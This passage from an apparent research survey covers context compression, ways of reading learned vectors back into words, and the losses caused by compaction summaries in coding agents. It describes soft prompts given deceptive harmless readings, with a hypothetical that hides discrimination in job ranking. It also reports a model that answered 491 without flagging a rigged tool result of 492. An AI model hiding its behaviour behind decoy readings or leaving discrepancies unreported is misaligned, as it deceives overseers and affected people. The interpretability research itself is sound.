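| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

On four of the five tasks, the reading matched at least 94 percent of the decoy, usually differing by one word, and accuracy fell by no more than 2 percent of its original value. The last task was slightly worse on both measures. One prompt sorted news by topic with 89 percent accuracy but read, word for word, as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews but read as a line of computer code.

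Khashabi and colleagues also trained prompts whose nearest words correctly described the task. These prompts lost about 1.5 percent of their accuracy on average, as did prompts whose nearest words were irrelevant to the task, so a correct description did not reduce the loss.

The trick worked less well with very short prompts. With four vectors, the overlap with the decoy stayed below 60 percent, but with 14 or more it was nearly complete. The trick was easier with larger models. On the two-class film reviews, the loss of accuracy fell from 1.2 percent for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 percent for the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

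Vectors that read as the same word can affect a model differently. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "red" at (1, 0) and "blue" at (0, 1). The vectors (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.3) and (1.2, −0.5) would all read as "red" because they are closer to "red" than to "blue". But the model computes with the exact numbers, so it can respond differently to each. Every token has a region of vectors around it that read as that token. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that deep networks can turn small differences within a region into large differences in output, which would explain why the effect grows with model size.

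They also describe how someone could abuse this. A company might sell a soft prompt for ranking job applications and show customers its harmless nearest-word reading, while the prompt puts a minority group at a disadvantage.

The experiment shows that a nearest-word reading is not evidence of what a prompt does. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces plausible but false readings, because these prompts needed a special penalty and a starting point at the decoy. It also doesn't rule out other ways of putting vectors into words. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) object that nearest-word readings treat each vector in isolation. Their method has the model generate a description of the prompt, and the descriptions are often accurate.

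### From task prompts to compressed documents

The same geometry applies to documents. Any vector that takes the place of a token embedding shares its nearest word with countless other vectors, so a nearest-word reading of a compressed contract could be just as misleading. Some designs, such as gist tokens and 500xCompressor, don't allow such a reading at all because they pass on keys and values, which have no counterparts in the embedding table.

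It is an open question whether someone could give a compressed document a decoy reading without losing its content. Khashabi and colleagues tested prompts that each serve a whole task, and only mention the possibility of prompts made for a single input. A prompt for sorting reviews has to convey one rule, while the vectors for a contract have to convey names, amounts and exceptions, which leaves less room to adjust them to fit a decoy. There may still be enough room, because at a compression ratio of 16 the text needs only a fraction of the capacity that Kuratov and colleagues measured.

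Producing such readings would also take a different kind of training. Khashabi and colleagues optimised each prompt separately, but a compressor has to produce vectors for any text in a single pass. To make those vectors read as something harmless, someone would have to train the compressor to do this.

For checking a reading, the most useful difference between a compressed document and a soft prompt is that the document has an original text. Anyone who kept a copy of a compressed contract, for example, can compare it with the reading and see where the two disagree. A soft prompt is learned from examples of a task, so there is no original wording to check a reading against.

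## Turning learned vectors back into language

To compare a compressed contract with its original, someone must first turn the vectors back into words, and looking up the word nearest to each vector doesn't do that. Newer methods use a language model to translate the vectors. If these translations were reliable, it might matter little that people can't read the vectors directly, because anyone with a reason to look could have them translated. But the words would have to come from the vector rather than from what the model would have produced without it. Most disputes about these methods concern how to tell which of the two a translation reflects.

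### Asking for a copy

The simplest approach is to give the answering model the vectors and ask it to repeat the text. Systems trained partly on reconstruction are already prepared for this. If the copy is exact, the vectors and the model together contain enough information to produce the text, but the model may have supplied much of it. How much a correct word reveals about the vector depends on how likely the model was to write that word without the vector:

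evidence = log₂(1 / p) bits

Here p is the probability of the word given only the words before it. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to strawberries being red and 0.02 to their being white. Copying "red" correctly provides only 0.07 bits of evidence that the vector recorded the colour, while copying "white" provides 5.6 bits. An invoice number of eight random digits provides about 27 bits, since the model has a one in 100 million chance of guessing it. Most of the evidence from an exact copy of a contract therefore comes from its names, amounts and unusual exceptions, which are the details that compressors tend to lose.

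A fluent copy with mistakes is harder to interpret. When the model of Li, Wang and colleagues decodes Z-tokens, it also draws on the words it has already written, and restricting it to the ordinary vocabulary keeps its output well formed. Only the Z-tokens contain information about the source. If they don't specify whether a strawberry was white or red, the decoder picks a colour, and the next sentence has to fit that choice. A reader of the decoded text would not see that the colour was missing from the Z-tokens.

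Such a mistake doesn't prove that the vectors lost the fact, because the decoder may have failed to extract it. We can learn more by running the decoder again with a different document's vectors. Details that appear in both copies probably come from the model. Sampling several copies from the same vectors could also help, since details that the vectors determine should stay the same while guesses vary. But a guess as strong as the red strawberry would appear in nearly every copy.

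### Asking for a description

Soft prompts have no original text to copy, so in 2024 Ramati and colleagues asked for a description instead. Their method, InSPEcT, is a version of Patchscopes, a technique in which a program copies vectors from one run of a model into another:

1. The program runs the model on the soft prompt and saves the vector at each position after a chosen layer.
2. It starts a second run on an ordinary text. This text describes several other tasks and their classes, and ends with one placeholder token for each vector in the soft prompt.
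3. At a chosen layer of the second run, it overwrites the vectors at the placeholders with the saved ones.
4. The model continues the text. After several task descriptions it tends to write another, and only the copied vectors contain information about what this task is.

Ramati and colleagues tested this with two Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the five tasks that Khashabi and colleagues had used. They excluded the task of identifying answer types from their results because both the soft prompts and the descriptions were poor. On the other four tasks, the best descriptions named every class and reached a word overlap of 0.8 to 0.9 with reference descriptions, where 1 is a perfect match. One description of a prompt for sorting news was "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world". Soft prompts that performed better also produced better descriptions.

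Ramati and colleagues also linked the descriptions to the model's behaviour. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, certain words happen to occur more often with certain answers, so a model can learn to rely on those words and ignore the meaning. The researchers asked which features the soft prompt used. When the reply contained one of these words, the model tended to give the associated answer too often for examples with that word, but when the reply didn't contain it, there was no such bias on average. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, but it is still a correlation, because they did not edit a description, turn it back into a soft prompt and check whether the bias changed.

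Someone has to choose the two layers, and *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) reports that most choices give nonsense. A model with 32 layers has 1,024 combinations, and trying them all took about 25 minutes per task on an A100 processor. The search picks the combination whose output best matches a known description. An unfamiliar prompt has no such description, so the combination has to be chosen on other tasks and may not work.

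### Training a translator

In May 2026, Kongsomjit and colleagues replaced this search with a trained model. For training data, they had a language model generate 5,500 small classification tasks, each with five closely related labels and 100 sentences per label. They trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each task, then used LoRA to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out each task's labels when given that task's vectors.

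On tasks it had not seen in training, the translator named 80 percent of the labels, while InSPEcT named none, even with a pair of layers tuned on the training tasks. One of the soft prompts was for sorting sentences by whether they were about drums, pianos, violins, flutes or guitars. For this prompt, the translator wrote "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum, harp, cello, banjo", and InSPEcT produced a question about whether Shakespeare or Marlowe had written a text.

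The translator's answer is impressive, but three of the eight instruments it lists have nothing to do with the task. The translator seems to have detected the theme and added instruments from its training, and a reader with only the answer could not tell which five were right.

Another version learned from 539 more varied tasks, such as writing questions or summarising. Its descriptions were much less similar to the real instructions, with a word overlap of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 for InSPEcT. Kongsomjit and colleagues also gave the descriptions to the model as ordinary prompts in place of the vectors. On average, the descriptions retained 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance. This test is demanding because sounding right isn't enough, and the result means that the descriptions conveyed something useful but left out most of what made the soft prompts work.

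The training examples are also a problem, because the translator learned to output the official description of each task. Nobody knows how to state what a soft prompt has actually learned. If a prompt had picked up a shortcut, as in SNLI, training would still have rewarded the translator for giving the official description. Compressed documents avoid this problem, since the source text is known and can serve as the correct answer. But a translator trained to output the source text is just a copying decoder, and it would fill gaps as other such decoders do.

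### Activation oracles

A person checking a compressed document usually has a particular question, which neither a copy of the document nor a general description is guaranteed to answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. An activation is the list of numbers at one position after a given layer, and it changes with every input. The oracle is a copy of the model whose activations it reads, fine-tuned with LoRA.

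The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer, a placeholder for each activation and a question, for example whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each activation to the vector at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's vector, v is the activation, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The division and multiplication give the added part the same length as h, so activations from different layers are added at the same strength.

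Training used about a million examples. Some were questions about an instruction the other model had received, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle received the activations for a stretch of up to 20 tokens and had to predict the tokens just before or after it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only 10 hours on one H100 processor.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the oracle could find something that wasn't in the input. They used 20 models that other researchers had trained for the word game Taboo, each of which gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle had never trained on activations from models like these. It named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method for reading a model's internals. The word did not appear in the prompt, so the oracle must have found it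 in the activations.

The wording of a question can also influence an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained similar oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10 percent in either direction. For a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently invented an explanation about making a brand name memorable. The question suggests what a suitable answer would look like. An oracle asked whether a compressed medical record mentions a penicillin allergy will answer whether or not the vectors contain that information.

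### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a reader that needs neither questions nor correct answers to learn from. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through some restricted form. In a natural language autoencoder, that form is English text. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes it as a round trip from an activation to a text and back. A copy of the model, called the verbaliser, writes a description z of the activation h. A second copy, cut off after the layer that h came from, is the reconstructor R. It receives only the description and has to produce the activation. Training minimises the squared distance between the two, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

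loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser samples descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that help the reconstructor get closest to h.

To report how well this works, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

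where h̄ is the mean of all the activations. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), each squared error is 0.08, so the fraction explained is 1 − 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.84.

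The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The remaining 20 to 40 percent may still be important, because squared distance gives the most weight to large differences between vectors, and two activations that differ only in which person they refer to may be close together.

The loss does not require the description to be readable or even true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised the verbaliser for moving far from what it had learned from them. In early runs without the summaries, the descriptions sometimes turned into garbled text while the score went up. The researchers also tested whether readable descriptions might contain a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly,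 so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to matter most.

Editing a description can change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the descriptions of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse and carrots with cheese in the description, converted the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, and the most common endings after the edit were "mouse" and "house".

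In another case, closer to the problem of stored context, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer, and a separate analysis of the model's internals supported this. The tool's answer was in the context, so even a perfect copy of the context would have given the wrong idea of what the model used. Methods that read activations can at least be used to look for what it relied on.

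### Wrong details

The descriptions are much less reliable about details. For example, the verbaliser wrongly described a passage on Korean historical records as naming a particular chronicle. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 percent of the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28 percent of its claims about people, places and other entities, and 24 percent of those about other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. This may be good enough for investigating why a model behaves strangely, but someone checking a compressed contract already knows the theme and needs the names, dates and amounts.

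*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also describes an experiment on how much the initial summaries matter. The researchers trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and older model. For one they used ordinary summaries, and for another they told Claude to make every statement false. Another Claude model then judged the claims in the finished descriptions:

| Initial summaries | Fraction of variance explained | Plausible claims after initial training | Plausible claims at the end |
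|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstruct activations almost equally well, though nearly everything one of them writes is false. Training the other for reconstruction made its descriptions less accurate.

One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word explained 0.67 of the variance, nearly as much as one trained on full descriptions. The false claims may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. If the verbaliser always calls a recipe a text about dogs, the reconstructor can learn that "dogs" stands for recipes.

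Training for reconstruction did remove some useless content. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12 percent of the reinforcement training. The sentence was always the same, so it took up space without helping to tell one activation from another. A false claim that varies with the text can help with this, so training does not select against it.

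These results come from one small model and a small training set. The Claude descriptions are far more accurate, even though the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder explains less variance than the Qwen one (0.61 against 0.70), so explaining more variance does not indicate more truthful descriptions.

### Whether identifying a vector explains it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is a flaw in the criterion itself and that more training would not fix it. To reconstruct an activation, a description has to distinguish it from other activations, but it doesn't have to say correctly what the activation does. In their example, a description says that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. Someone could delete the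 second part or replace it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the edit moved the reconstructed vector.

An obvious reply is that, in the steering experiments, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description changed the poem. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words have an effect, but point out that the evidence comes from intervening in the model and observing its output, not from the reconstruction score. They also think such interventions are compatible with more than one account of what the activation represents.

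Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the text rather than truth. If training favoured true claims, the share of false ones should fall during training, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed about the same.

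The objection seems right about the score, but how much it matters depends on what the reader is used for. Someone who asks why a model acted as it did needs a true account of what its activations do, and often has no independent way to check one. Someone who asks what a compressed contract contains needs claims about a text, which anyone with the contract can check directly. For stored context, a good reconstruction score is some evidence that the content can be recovered, but no evidence that a description of how the model uses it is faithful.

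### Whether the reader reports its own knowledge

Suppose a model reads a text about the United States, and a reader of its activations correctly says that the currency is the dollar. The reader may have found the dollar in the activations. It may also have found only "United States" and added the rest itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with six sets of similar questions. They compared Patchscopes and LIT, a trained reader much like an activation oracle, with the same language model given the original text and no activations at all:

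| What the reader uses | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One activation, through Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Activations of all tokens, through LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Original text, no activations | 64% | 68% |

Since neither method beat the text alone on average, good scores on these questions don't show that a reader has learned anything about what the model itself knows. In a further experiment, a separate network recovered the input text from the activations, and an ordinary model answering from the recovered text did about as well as LIT on most of the six sets. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues used models whose knowledge differed from the reader's, the descriptions often contained things the reader knew but the other model didn't.

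Recovering the input is encouraging for compressed context, because the input is what a person checking the vectors wants to see. But these were uncompressed activations for every token, so they had far more room for the text. The reader's own knowledge is a bigger problem. With the altered texts from *When Less is More*, for example, a reader that gives Germany as Einstein's birthplace may be relying on what it learned in training, even if the vectors accurately record "France".

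Not every result has this explanation. The secret words in the Taboo models were not in the input, and the oracle had no knowledge of its own about which word belonged to which model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide further evidence that readers respond to the vector itself. They used the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for four openly available models, and gave the verbalisers vectors of a kind that had not occurred in training:

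combined vector = h("king") − h("man") + h("woman")

Across thousands of such analogies, the descriptions named the expected word, here "queen", 80 to 87 percent of the time, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. For analogies where the activation of the third word alone never led the verbaliser to the expected word, the combined vector still did so 77 to 82 percent of the time. Picking up a general topic and guessing the rest would not explain why the descriptions left out the subtracted word. But these analogies are common knowledge, so the test can't show whether a verbaliser would get an arbitrary amount or date right.

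### Blind spots

Readers can also fail to report something that is plainly in the vector. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with five different secret words, and then trained oracles on the activations of these models. One might expect an oracle to become especially good at reading the model it trained on. For models that gave hints willingly and had trained only on the game, the opposite happened:

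| What the oracle trained on | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

A simple classifier could still detect the secret word in the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle but was missing from its answer. Bersia and Gaintseva suggest that an oracle learns what to report as well as how to read activations. The word left a trace in the activations throughout training, whatever the question was, so the oracle may have learned that the word was never worth mentioning. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse questions about the word, and the differences between them were smaller.

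The oracle trained on the original model worked very well, so using a reader with more general training is a sensible remedy. Comparing readers with different training would also help. This may be harder for learned context vectors, because a reader for them would probably have to train on vectors from the same compressor. If a hospital trained a reader on its own records, the reader might learn to ignore whatever all the records have in common.

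### Readers for compressed context

The experiments with InSPEcT and the translator used soft prompts, and the other experiments with descriptions, oracles and autoencoders used ordinary activations. None used learned context vectors. Published tests on compressed context seem to be rare, apart from copying tests such as those by Łajewska and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues.

*Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) comes closer to reading a compressed vector, though it doesn't put one into words. Its compressor turns a prompt into a weighted sum of its tokens' activations, so a person can look up each token's weight. Keywords and names receive high weights and words like "the" receive low ones, a pattern that also held in 100 rewordings of a question about a company's industry. The weights show what went into the vector, but not what a model can still recover from it.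 They are also useless without the original prompt.

An existing reader would probably not work on learned context vectors straight away. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a Ministral model to read Llama activations, it got none of the questions about currencies right, while a Llama reader got 79 percent. Vectors from a separate compressor may be just as unfamiliar to it. A possible workaround is to have the answering model process the vectors first and then read its activations at those positions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that autoencoders mostly still work after light further training of the model they were made for. These studies did not test whether the autoencoders would work on activations that come from compressed text.

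Another obstacle is the amount of text and computation required. The verbaliser of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and they consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A text of 65,536 tokens compressed 16 times becomes 4,096 vectors. Describing them all at that length would take about 2 million tokens, 31 times as many as the original text. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement stage of training alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Keeping the original as plain text would take about 0.3 MB and no computation, though it would not show what the vectors retain.

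Omissions are especially hard to find by reading a description of the vectors. If the description of a compressed medical record leaves out an allergy, a doctor can't tell whether the allergy was lost in compression, lost when the vectors were turned back into text, or never in the record.

Compressed documents have an advantage over ordinary activations for testing a reader, because researchers can choose the source text. They could write two versions of a medical record that differ only in one unpredictable detail, such as a dose, compress both, and ask the reader for the dose. A reader that gives the right dose for each version must be getting it from the vectors. If it gives the same dose for both, researchers could train a simple classifier on many such pairs to find out whether the vectors still distinguish the doses. They could also ask the answering model for the dose, to see whether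 it recovers the same information as the reader.

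## Summaries in ordinary language: how they are made, what they cost and what they lose

A summary in ordinary language needs no decoder or trained reader, and most coding agents already rely on such summaries for compaction.

### One compaction, step by step

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to fix a TypeError in a file called main.py. The model requests the file, finds the problem on line 42, patches it and runs the tests. The harness, the program around the model, carries out each action and adds the result to the context. The test output is so long that the context passes a set limit, and the harness has to compact it.

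Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) and Pi's *Compaction Reference* describe how this works in Pi, an open-source coding agent:

1. After each turn, Pi checks the size of the context. According to Pi's *Compaction & Branch Summarization*, it compacts when the context exceeds the model's window minus a reserve of 16,384 tokens, which leaves room for the reply. For a window of 200,000 tokens, the limit is 183,616.
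2. Pi counts backwards from the newest message until it reaches about 20,000 tokens, usually 5 to 20 turns. It keeps these turns word for word.
3. It sends everything older to a language model in a separate request. The instructions ask for a structured summary with sections for the goal, the progress so far and the key decisions. If Pi has compacted the session before, the earlier summary goes into the request too.
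4. The model writes the summary.
5. Pi saves the summary as plain text. The next request contains the usual instructions and tool descriptions, the summary, the recent turns and the user's new message.

From then on, the older part of the session reaches the model only through the summary. If the summary leaves out the failing tests, the agent may never finish the repair. If it leaves out the decision about line 42, the model's context may contain no record that a fix was already chosen. Agents often keep the full transcript in storage, but the model doesn't work from it.

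Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used more detailed instructions in *Beyond Token Savings*. Their template has five sections: the task, the files modified, the files examined, "execution anchors" and the current state. The anchors are commands, test results and error messages that the agent will need again, quoted exactly where possible. The template also forbids speculation.

Agents differ in when they compact and how much they leave untouched. The settings below for Codex come from Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *CTXAgent*, and those for the last three agents from Satish and colleagues:

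| Agent | When it compacts | What stays word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | 16,384 tokens before the window is full | About 20,000 recent tokens |
| Codex | At 90 percent of the window or earlier | Recent messages from the user |
| Gemini CLI | At 50 percent of the window | The latest 30 percent |
| Claude Code | Close to the limit | Nothing |
| OpenHands | After 80 events | The first few events and the latest ones |

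Compaction affects much of the work such agents do. Satish and colleagues cite a study of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions in which the sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44 percent of all tokens. The median compaction removed 73 percent of the context.

### What it costs to write a summary

The 65,536-token text from the earlier example can stand for a session. Suppose the same 4-billion-parameter model writes a 2,000-token summary of it on one H200. For every token of the summary, the processor has to read 8 GB of parameters and 9.66 GB of cache. The summary itself adds to the cache as it grows, by 0.15 GB on average. An H200 can read about 4,800 GB per second, so the whole summary takes:

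2,000 × (8 + 9.66 + 0.15) / 4,800 ≈ 7.4 seconds

A real system would take longer, because it never quite reaches the full reading speed. The session is 33 times as long as the summary, but processing it takes only about 1.8 seconds at the processor's peak speed, because prefill handles all tokens together. Learned vectors avoid the slow writing step, and Li and colleagues' system produced its first output token after 0.21 seconds at about this length.

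If the harness adds the summary request to the end of the session, the server can reuse the session's cache and the model can start writing almost at once. Pi instead sends a separate request with different instructions at the beginning, so the summarising model has to process the old messages again. Since the cache isn't reused anyway, Pi can give the job to a different model without extra processing.

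After compaction, most of the old cache can't be reused, because the keys and values of the recent turns depend on the earlier text, which has changed. In the example, processing a 2,000-token summary and 20,000 retained tokens adds about 0.3 seconds.

Batching reduces the processor time per summary but lengthens the wait. The H200's memory can hold at most 13 such sessions. In a batch of that size, each step reads about 136 GB, so every user waits about 56 seconds for a summary. Each summary then takes 4.3 seconds of processor time instead of 7.4.

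Writing a summary saves time overall if the session continues for long enough. If the 2,000-token summary replaces the whole session, each further token requires 9.4 GB less reading. For a single user, the model has to generate about 3,800 more tokens before the total saving equals the reading that the summary required.

The cost and delay are easier to notice with larger models. Tirmazi and colleagues consider Claude Fable 5 summarizing an 800,000-token session in 100,000 tokens. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the summary costs $13, and at 65 tokens per second it takes about 26 minutes to write. This is why agents don't write a new summary of the full history for every question. A 2,000-token summary takes about half a minute at the same speed.

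Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* calls the summary the most expensive call in a session, because it comes when the context is largest, and recommends using a smaller model for it. Satish and colleagues found that this can lower an agent's success rate. An agent based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 53 percent of 25 programming tasks when it wrote its own summaries, 37 percent when a 9-billion-parameter model wrote them, and 28 percent when a 12-billion-parameter model did. Neither smaller model made the agent faster. Judging by its name, the agent's own model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so the smaller models may have needed more computation per token.

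### What agents lose

To separate the effects of different kinds of compaction, Satish and colleagues ran agents nearly 35,000 times, using three openly available models and 65 combinations of method, timing and strength. The main tests used 100 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 40 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each. These are the shares of bugs fixed:

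| What happens to the older context | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.0% | 55.7% | 41.0% |
| Placeholders replace old tool outputs | 53.7% | 53.0% | 38.7% |
| Free-form summary of everything | 42.0% | 52.7% | 28.3% |
| Structured summary of everything | 43.0% | 47.3% | 29.0% |
| Placeholders, then free-form summary | 52.0% | 54.3% | 36.3% |

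Summarising the entire history did worst for all three models. Removing old tool outputs did much better, perhaps because an agent can open a file again but can't easily reconstruct why it made a decision. Keeping the most recent messages word for word raised the success rate of structured summaries by 6.7 to 8.7 percentage points.

The summaries often saved little time or money. With the free-form summary, the Qwen agent used 59 percent as many tokens as without compaction, but it took just as long and its estimated input cost fell by only 7 percent. Every compaction makes the server process text it could otherwise have read from its cache, and Satish and colleagues put the price of processing that text at ten times the price of cached text. On Terminal-Bench, writing summaries took 28 to 46 percent of the running time in successful attempts.

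An agent can also get a similar overall score while solving different tasks. The Qwen agent fixed 53 bugs without compaction and 52 when placeholders came before the summary, but the 52 included seven it hadn't fixed without compaction and lacked eight that it had. Some of this difference must be chance, since even an unchanged agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks every time.

These were fairly small models under harsh conditions. Compaction began at 13,000 to 21,000 tokens in the bug-fixing tests and at only 3,000 or 4,000 on Terminal-Bench, far earlier than in everyday use. Busch and colleagues tested much stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in four harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. In sessions of 35 to 212 turns, they planted facts, short-lived observations and standing instructions among programming tasks. One such instruction was to end every reply with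 a certain line. The agents forgot only one planted fact or observation across all the sessions.

Busch and colleagues also cite a study in which constraints that a user had mentioned in passing survived compaction only about 17 percent of the time. Their own planted facts were short and explicit, so a summariser could easily recognise them as worth keeping. A remark whose importance becomes clear only later is probably more likely to be lost.

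### Missing caveats and later questions

A summary can mislead even when every statement in it is accurate. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 sections of quarterly reports in which management discusses its results and 297 transcripts of calls with investors, all from large American companies. GPT-5.4-mini summarised each document to about 4 percent of its length. Two other models then read either the summary or the full document three times and judged whether the outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish.

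The summary changed the judgement for 31.5 percent of the reports and 24.9 percent of the calls. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model's judgement can vary between readings of the same text, but rereading the full text changed only 7.0 and 5.7 percent of the judgements.

Much of the problem seems to come from missing qualifications. Lee and colleagues split the documents into single facts and marked those that put a headline result into perspective, such as caveats, comparisons or opposing trends. Such facts made up 25 percent of the reports but only 9 percent of the summaries. Adding the missing context back to summaries that had changed a judgement restored the original judgement in 37 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 percent for the same number of random or routine facts.

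With instructions to include caveats and comparisons, the share of changed judgements for the reports fell from 31.5 to 21.2 percent. Different summarisers also shifted the outlook in different directions, so part of the distortion depends on which model writes the summary. But the experiment measured the judgements of two models, and nobody checked whether the judgements based on the full text were good.

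Another problem is that whoever writes a summary doesn't know what the next question will be. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 short texts that each come with several questions. If a compressor shortens a text about Pushkin for the question of whether he was a published author, it may drop the sentence about his transfer from the capital in 1820, which the next question asks about.

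Two models summarised each text in a quarter of its length. When the models knew the first question before summarising, a reader model using their summaries judged 88.5 and 89.2 percent of the proposed answers to that question correctly, about as many as with the full text. On later questions, the same summaries were no better than deleting sentences at random. One model's summaries did 2.9 points worse, and the other's did 0.9 points better, which could be chance. Summaries written without a particular question in mind beat random deletion by 7.6 and 10.9 points.

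This suggests that a coding agent's summary should cover more than the current task. But that takes space, and it is hard to know in advance how much is enough.

### A limit for every summary

Tirmazi and colleagues turn this into a mathematical question. In their model, one function condenses the history X into a message of at most B bits. A question q arrives only afterwards, and a second function has to answer it from the message alone:

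answer = interpret(condense(X), q)

Communication theory studies the same problem. Alice knows X and may send Bob one message, and Bob must then answer a question that Alice hasn't seen. Alice does what the summariser does, and Bob does what the model does later. The smallest adequate summary is therefore as long as the smallest adequate message, and there are many results about such messages.

One of them concerns an agent that has recorded which software packages a project uses. Later, the user may ask whether any of them appears on some list of insecure packages. To answer correctly for every possible list, the summary has to identify the exact set of packages. If the project uses N packages out of U that exist, this takes at least:

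bits ≥ N × log₂(U / N)

For 1,000 packages out of a million, that is about 10,000 bits. Since a token can hold at most about 17 bits, the summary needs at least about 580 tokens, however capable the model that writes it. This limit applies only if the summary must be ready for any list and the agent can't look at the project again, though a coding agent usually can.

The same theory shows why writing a new text can be better than keeping parts of the old one. Suppose an agent has to remember which of 1,024 possible items occurred, and each item takes 10 bits to write down. A method that can only keep or drop items may need 10,240 bits, while one that can write anything needs only 1,024, using one bit per possible item to record whether it occurred.

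Tirmazi and colleagues also measured how close a commercial service comes to the limit. They put 15,000 web addresses into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's compaction service condense them. They told the service that the only later questions would be whether a given address had been on the list. The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, or roughly 1,800 characters.

Half of the 200 test addresses had been on the list. With the summary, the model was wrong 50.5 to 55.5 percent of the time in three runs, which is no better than chance. With the full list in context, it was wrong 2 percent of the time. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this purpose, would have been wrong about 32 percent of the time at the same size, and the best possible method about 26 percent. A better method could therefore have avoided many of the errors, but no summary of this length could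 have been reliable. Few people need an agent to memorise 15,000 arbitrary addresses, and the result is weak evidence about ordinary sessions, but it does suggest that prose is a poor way to store long lists.

### Summaries of summaries

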